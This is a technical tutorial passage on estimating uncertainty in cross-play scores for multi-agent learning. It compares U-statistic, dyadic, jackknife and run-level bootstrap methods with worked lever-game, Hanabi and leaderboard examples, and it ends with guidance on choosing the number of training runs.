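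Training time is a serious obstacle to using disjoint pairs. Forkel and colleagues used them for their graphs, but their two-player Hanabi graph has four runs at each setting, which gives only two pairs. A 95% *t* interval from two observations extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the mean. For their main Hanabi results they kept the usual formula, partly to match earlier papers and partly because one two-player run took more than 40 hours.

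In their study of Yokai, Wolski and colleagues paired each run with one run from its own version of the code and one from every other version. The pairs are therefore independent within any one comparison of versions, but not across the whole study. With 11 versions and eight runs of each, there are 44 pairs within versions and 440 between them, and every run appears in ten of the 440. The published interval for different versions is about a third as wide as the one for the same version. This is close to the ratio of $1/\sqrt{10}$ expected if all 440 pairs were independent, so the interval for different versions is probably too narrow.

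Disjoint pairing makes the interval easier to calculate, but it doesn't change the expected score. Wolski and colleagues also argue that it limits the influence of weak runs, but on average weak runs appear in the same share of pairs whether the evaluator uses a random disjoint pairing or all possible pairs. In one version, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest, which makes that share 64% (18 of the 28 possible pairs).

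### Formulas for all the pairs

An evaluator who wants to keep all 45 pairs can estimate the effect of the shared runs from the scores. Huang (2026) describes three ways to do this in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*. With eight A runs and two B runs, 29 of the 45 pairs match, so the cross-play score is 0.644.

The *U-statistic formula* needs an estimate of $\zeta_1$. To get it, the evaluator multiplies the scores of two pairs that share a run, averages this product over all such combinations, and subtracts the average product for two pairs that share no run. Here the estimate is $0.467-0.378=0.089$. Huang then uses only the largest part of the variance, $4\zeta_1/S$.

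The *dyadic* formula works with each pair's deviation from the average, $r_{ij}=X_{ij}-\overline{XP}$. (A dyad is a pair.) If $d_i$ is the sum of run $i$'s nine deviations, the estimated variance is

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i^2-\sum_{i<j}r_{ij}^2}{N^2}$$

Squaring $d_i$ brings in the products of scores that share run $i$, which the ordinary formula leaves out. It also counts each pair's own square twice, once for each of its runs, so the second sum removes the extra copy. An A run matches seven of its nine partners and the average run matches 5.8, so $d_i$ is 1.2 for an A run. A B run matches one partner, so its $d_i$ is −4.8.

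The *jackknife* is the easiest of the three to program:

1. Leave out run $i$ and calculate the cross-play score of the others, $\overline{XP}_{(-i)}$.
2. Calculate $P_i=S\,\overline{XP}-(S-1)\,\overline{XP}_{(-i)}$, which represents run $i$'s own contribution.
3. Do this for every run, and divide the standard deviation of the $P_i$ by $\sqrt S$ to get the standard error.

The next table gives each method's standard error for this outcome. The last column gives the chance that a nominal 95% interval contains the true score of 0.68, calculated over every possible result of ten lever runs.

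| Method | Standard error, eight A and two B | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs treated as independent | 0.07 | 50% |
| Dyadic formula | 0.15 | 77% |
| U-statistic formula | 0.19 | 77% |
| Jackknife | 0.20 | 77% |
| Five disjoint pairs, *t* interval | 0.24 if the B runs don't meet | 85% |

Allowing for shared runs helps a great deal, but ten runs are still too few for a reliable interval in this game. Disjoint pairs have the best coverage only because their intervals are so wide. Their interval for a score of 0.6 runs from −0.08 to 1.28, which covers every possible score.

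### Resampling whole runs

The bootstrap can also account for pairs that share a run if the evaluator resamples whole runs instead of pairs and recalculates the cross-play score from the pairs among the runs drawn.

But a resample usually contains some runs more than once. If it contains run 3 twice, one of its pairs is run 3 with itself, and that cell of the matrix holds a self-play score. On average, a share $1/S$ of the pairs in a resample match a run with itself. The 12 Hanabi agents that Hu and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, so including the self-play cells would centre their resampled scores near 4.3.

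Huang leaves the diagonal out. If a resample contains run $i$ $w_i$ times, its score is

$$\overline{XP}^{*}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_iw_jX_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j}$$

If all the draws pick the same run, no pairs remain, and the evaluator draws again. With three runs this happens one time in nine.

### When no run is more compatible than another

The two-lever game gives no reason to favour A, so the natural probability for A is 0.5. The usual theory does not apply at that value, because every run matches half of all possible partners and so $\zeta_1=0$. The variance formula reduces to $\zeta_2/N$, and the standard error for ten runs is 0.075, the same as for 45 independent pairs.

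The pairs are still not independent. If run 1 clashes with both run 2 and run 3, then runs 2 and 3 must match each other. As a result, the cross-play score does not follow a bell curve, however many runs there are. With ten runs, it can range from 0.444 to 1. About two-thirds of studies would report a score slightly below the true 0.5, and a few would report one far above it.

The formulas can then fail. If five of the ten runs settle on each lever, every run matches four of its nine partners. The score stays the same whichever run is left out, so the jackknife gives 0.444 with a standard error of zero. This even split happens in a quarter of studies.

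Language models can produce such a split. In one game that Hayler and colleagues tested, players can use either the highest-scoring strategy or one suggested by the meaning of the words. Three of Claude Opus 4.5's six programs used the strategy suggested by the words. If the other three all used the highest-scoring strategy, each program would be compatible with two of the other five, and the jackknife estimate of uncertainty in the share of compatible pairs would again be zero.

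When the runs fall into two clear groups like this, it is better to estimate the size of the groups. Three of the six programs follow the words, so the 95% interval for the true share $p$ of programs that do is about 12% to 88%. Two programs are compatible if they belong to the same group, which has probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so the interval for the share of compatible pairs is 0.5 to 0.79. The observed share is 6 of 15 pairs, or 0.4, which is below the lowest possible true value of 0.5.

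Huang suggests a check that catches many of these failures. The evaluator estimates the share of the variance that comes from differences between runs, the $4\zeta_1/S$ term, and trusts the formulas only if that share is at least half. When lever runs settle on A with probability 0.8, the check fails for exactly those ten-run results whose intervals miss the true score. This match is not guaranteed in other games, but the check takes almost no computation.

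### What an all-pairs average estimates

Huang's main argument is that nobody can choose the right interval before deciding what the average is meant to describe. The paper concerns leaderboards, but the same choices apply to training runs:

| Runs | Test episodes | What the average describes | What to resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | These runs in these episodes | Nothing, since the value is exact |
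| Fixed | A sample | These runs in general | Episodes |
| A sample | Fixed | The algorithm, in these episodes | Runs |
| A sample | A sample | The algorithm in general | Both |

To test the formulas against a known answer, Huang used a model identical to the lever example, with a true score of 0.68, and calculated the coverage exactly by going through every possible outcome:

| Runs | Pairs | Treated as independent | Allowing for shared runs | Truly independent pairs |
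|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 30.7% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| 80 | 3,160 | 22.0% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| 160 | 12,720 | 15.7% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

The last column is a control that uses the same score, number of pairs and simple formula as the third column, but every pair is a fresh draw. The simple formula works there, so it must fail in the third column because the pairs share runs. The table also shows that the better formulas need several dozen runs in this game before their coverage comes close to 95%.

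Huang then applied the methods to 134 entries on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. These agents never work together. A pair scores 1 if the two entries' success rates are within five points of each other and 0 otherwise. Of the 8,911 pairs, 15.9% were this close. Intervals that accounted for pairs sharing an entry were 2.4 to 2.9 times as wide as the one that treated the pairs as independent. This comparison is less informative than the exact model because the entries were not a random sample from a larger population, and Huang presents it only as a sensitivity analysis.

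The choice of pairs can change the average. On another leaderboard, AssistantBench, nine entries share five model names. The share of near ties was 69% over all pairs, but 52% when Huang left out pairs with the same model name and gave each combination of names equal weight. Researchers face the same choice in cross-play studies that mix network designs. The 12 Hanabi agents came from four designs with three seeds each, so 12 of their 66 pairs share a design. To estimate how the method works with a new design, researchers may need to resample by design, which leaves only four units.

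Huang recommends that researchers say which runs and tasks they treat as fixed, which pairs they include and how they weight those pairs. Huang also recommends that researchers who make claims about future entries name the population and say what might make its members depend on each other. The paper's other recommendations are to match the variance formula to what was sampled and, where a simulation allows it, to repeat the analysis with independent pairs as a control. The paper does not show how often published evaluations get this wrong, or whether correcting them would overturn any conclusions.

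Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) treat the set of models as fixed in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, which rates 39 language models using 147,015 episodes across ten games. They compute intervals by resampling episodes within each pair of models, and they state that the ratings depend on which models are included. This suits a leaderboard, whose readers want to know about the listed models.

In two of the same project's games, a team of two copies of one model plays a team of two copies of another. The program that decided when a comparison had enough data miscounted each episode of these games as four results, one for every pair of opponents. In simulations of one of the games, the program got the order wrong for 1.68% of the pairs of models it ranked confidently. Counting each episode once reduced this to 0.26%.

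### Different jobs and different partners

If the two players have different jobs, the evaluator should average each pair's two cells, $X_{ij}$ and $X_{ji}$, into one pair score. Treating the 90 cells of ten lever runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.049, less than a third of the correct value.

For two-player Hanabi with the small bonus for random choices, Forkel and colleagues report a cross-play score of 15.45 with a standard error of 1.89, calculated from the 12 cross-play cells of four runs. If a pair scores about the same whichever agent goes first, the standard error should instead be about 2.8, or larger if some runs are generally easier to play with than others.

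Their record of 24.45 with the large bonus looks safer. Those agents are almost fully compatible, so their cross-play average should vary about as much as their self-play average. The self-play scores come from separate runs and have a standard error of 0.02, far smaller than the 0.15 lead over the previous best.

Sometimes the two players come from different algorithms, for example ten hint-givers from one and eight partners from another. The rows and columns of the matrix are then separate samples, so the evaluator should resample each separately, and there is no diagonal to leave out.

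### The gap between self-play and cross-play

Both averages in the gap come from the same runs, so their errors are related. But the gap equals the average of the two-run gap $g_{ij}=\tfrac12(X_{ii}+X_{jj}-X_{ij}-X_{ji})$ over all pairs of runs. It is therefore another U-statistic, and the same formulas apply with $g_{ij}$ in place of the pair score. With the bootstrap, the evaluator recalculates both averages from each resample of runs and subtracts one from the other.

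Treating the self-play and cross-play averages as independent can greatly overstate the uncertainty in the gap between them. If every score is the sum of two players' skills, $g_{ij}$ is zero for every pair, because a skilled run raises both averages equally. Adding the two variances would still give a wide interval around zero. In the lever game, self-play is always 1, so no variation cancels and the gap has the same standard error as the cross-play score, 0.159.

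The comparison between versions of the Yokai code has the same structure. Both the within-version and between-version averages use the same 88 runs, so neither the published intervals nor their overlap measures the uncertainty in the difference between the averages. Wolski and colleagues could calculate that uncertainty by resampling runs within each version and recalculating both averages each time.

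### Teams of three or more

Larger teams reuse each run even more. Ten runs form 120 teams of three, and each run belongs to 36 of them. For teams of $n$, the main part of the variance is $n^2\zeta_1/S$, where $\zeta_1$ is now the variance across runs of a run's average score with all possible sets of teammates.

Suppose three players pull levers and score 1 only if all three match. If each run still settles on lever A with probability 0.8, the expected score is $0.8^3+0.2^3=0.52$. Ten runs can form 120 teams of three, and the standard error of the mean score over those teams is 0.239. Treating the teams as independent gives 0.046, about a fifth of the correct value. Using only three disjoint teams gives 0.288 and leaves one run unused.

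With few training runs, there may be only one possible team. Forkel and colleagues trained four runs for four-player Hanabi and five for five-player Hanabi. Five runs can fill five seats in 120 orders, but every order gives the same team. The published standard error of 0.12 for the five-player score of 21.27 therefore describes how much the seating matters, but not what another five runs would score.

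The effect of the large bonus is still convincing, since the five-player score with the small bonus was 0.32. A valid interval would need at least two separate teams, which means ten runs, and each run took more than 100 hours.

### Groups that a few runs can miss

Cross-play scores cluster by convention, and an interval cannot account for conventions that no run in the sample learned. If each run in the lever game settles on A with probability 0.8, there is about an 11% chance that all ten runs settle on A, in which case every method in this section gives a score of 1 with zero uncertainty.

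If 10% of runs belong to a different group, a sample of eight runs has a 43% chance of including none of them. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. With one member, we can test how the group's agents play with agents from other groups. Testing whether agents from different runs within the group can play with each other requires at least two members, and it takes 46 runs to have a 95% chance of including them.

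Publishing the whole matrix is more useful than publishing only an average and an interval, because a reader who sees one row of low scores will know that a rare convention exists and that its frequency is uncertain.

### Choosing the number of runs

An evaluator can plan a cross-play study as follows:

1. **Decide what the score should describe.** The steps below are for a claim about the algorithm.
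2. **Train about ten runs as a pilot** and let every run play with every other. Estimate $\zeta_1$ as in the U-statistic formula. To estimate $\zeta_2$, average the squares of the pair scores and subtract the average product for pairs that share no run.
3. **Find the smallest number of runs that gives the desired standard error**, using the variance formula. For the lever example with the true values:

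| Desired standard error | If pairs were independent | All pairs | Disjoint pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 runs | 24 runs | 44 runs |
| 0.05 | 14 runs | 94 runs | 176 runs |

4. **Allow for error in the pilot.** For a standard error of 0.10, a pilot with eight A runs and two B runs would suggest 37 runs, and one with seven and three would suggest 16. It is safer to plan for more than the estimate.
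5. **Decide how rare a convention would still matter.** If it is one that 20% of runs learn, at least 14 runs are necessary to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and for 10% the number is 29. Use this number if it is larger than the one from step 3.
6. **Play every pair for many episodes.** Forkel and colleagues could simulate 5,000 Hanabi games in about a quarter of a second, so all 576 cells for 24 runs would take less than three minutes. Training those runs would take more than 960 hours.
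7. **Choose the interval method before training the remaining runs**, and publish the matrix with the result. If the budget does not stretch to enough runs, present the average as a description of the runs that exist, without an interval for the algorithm.
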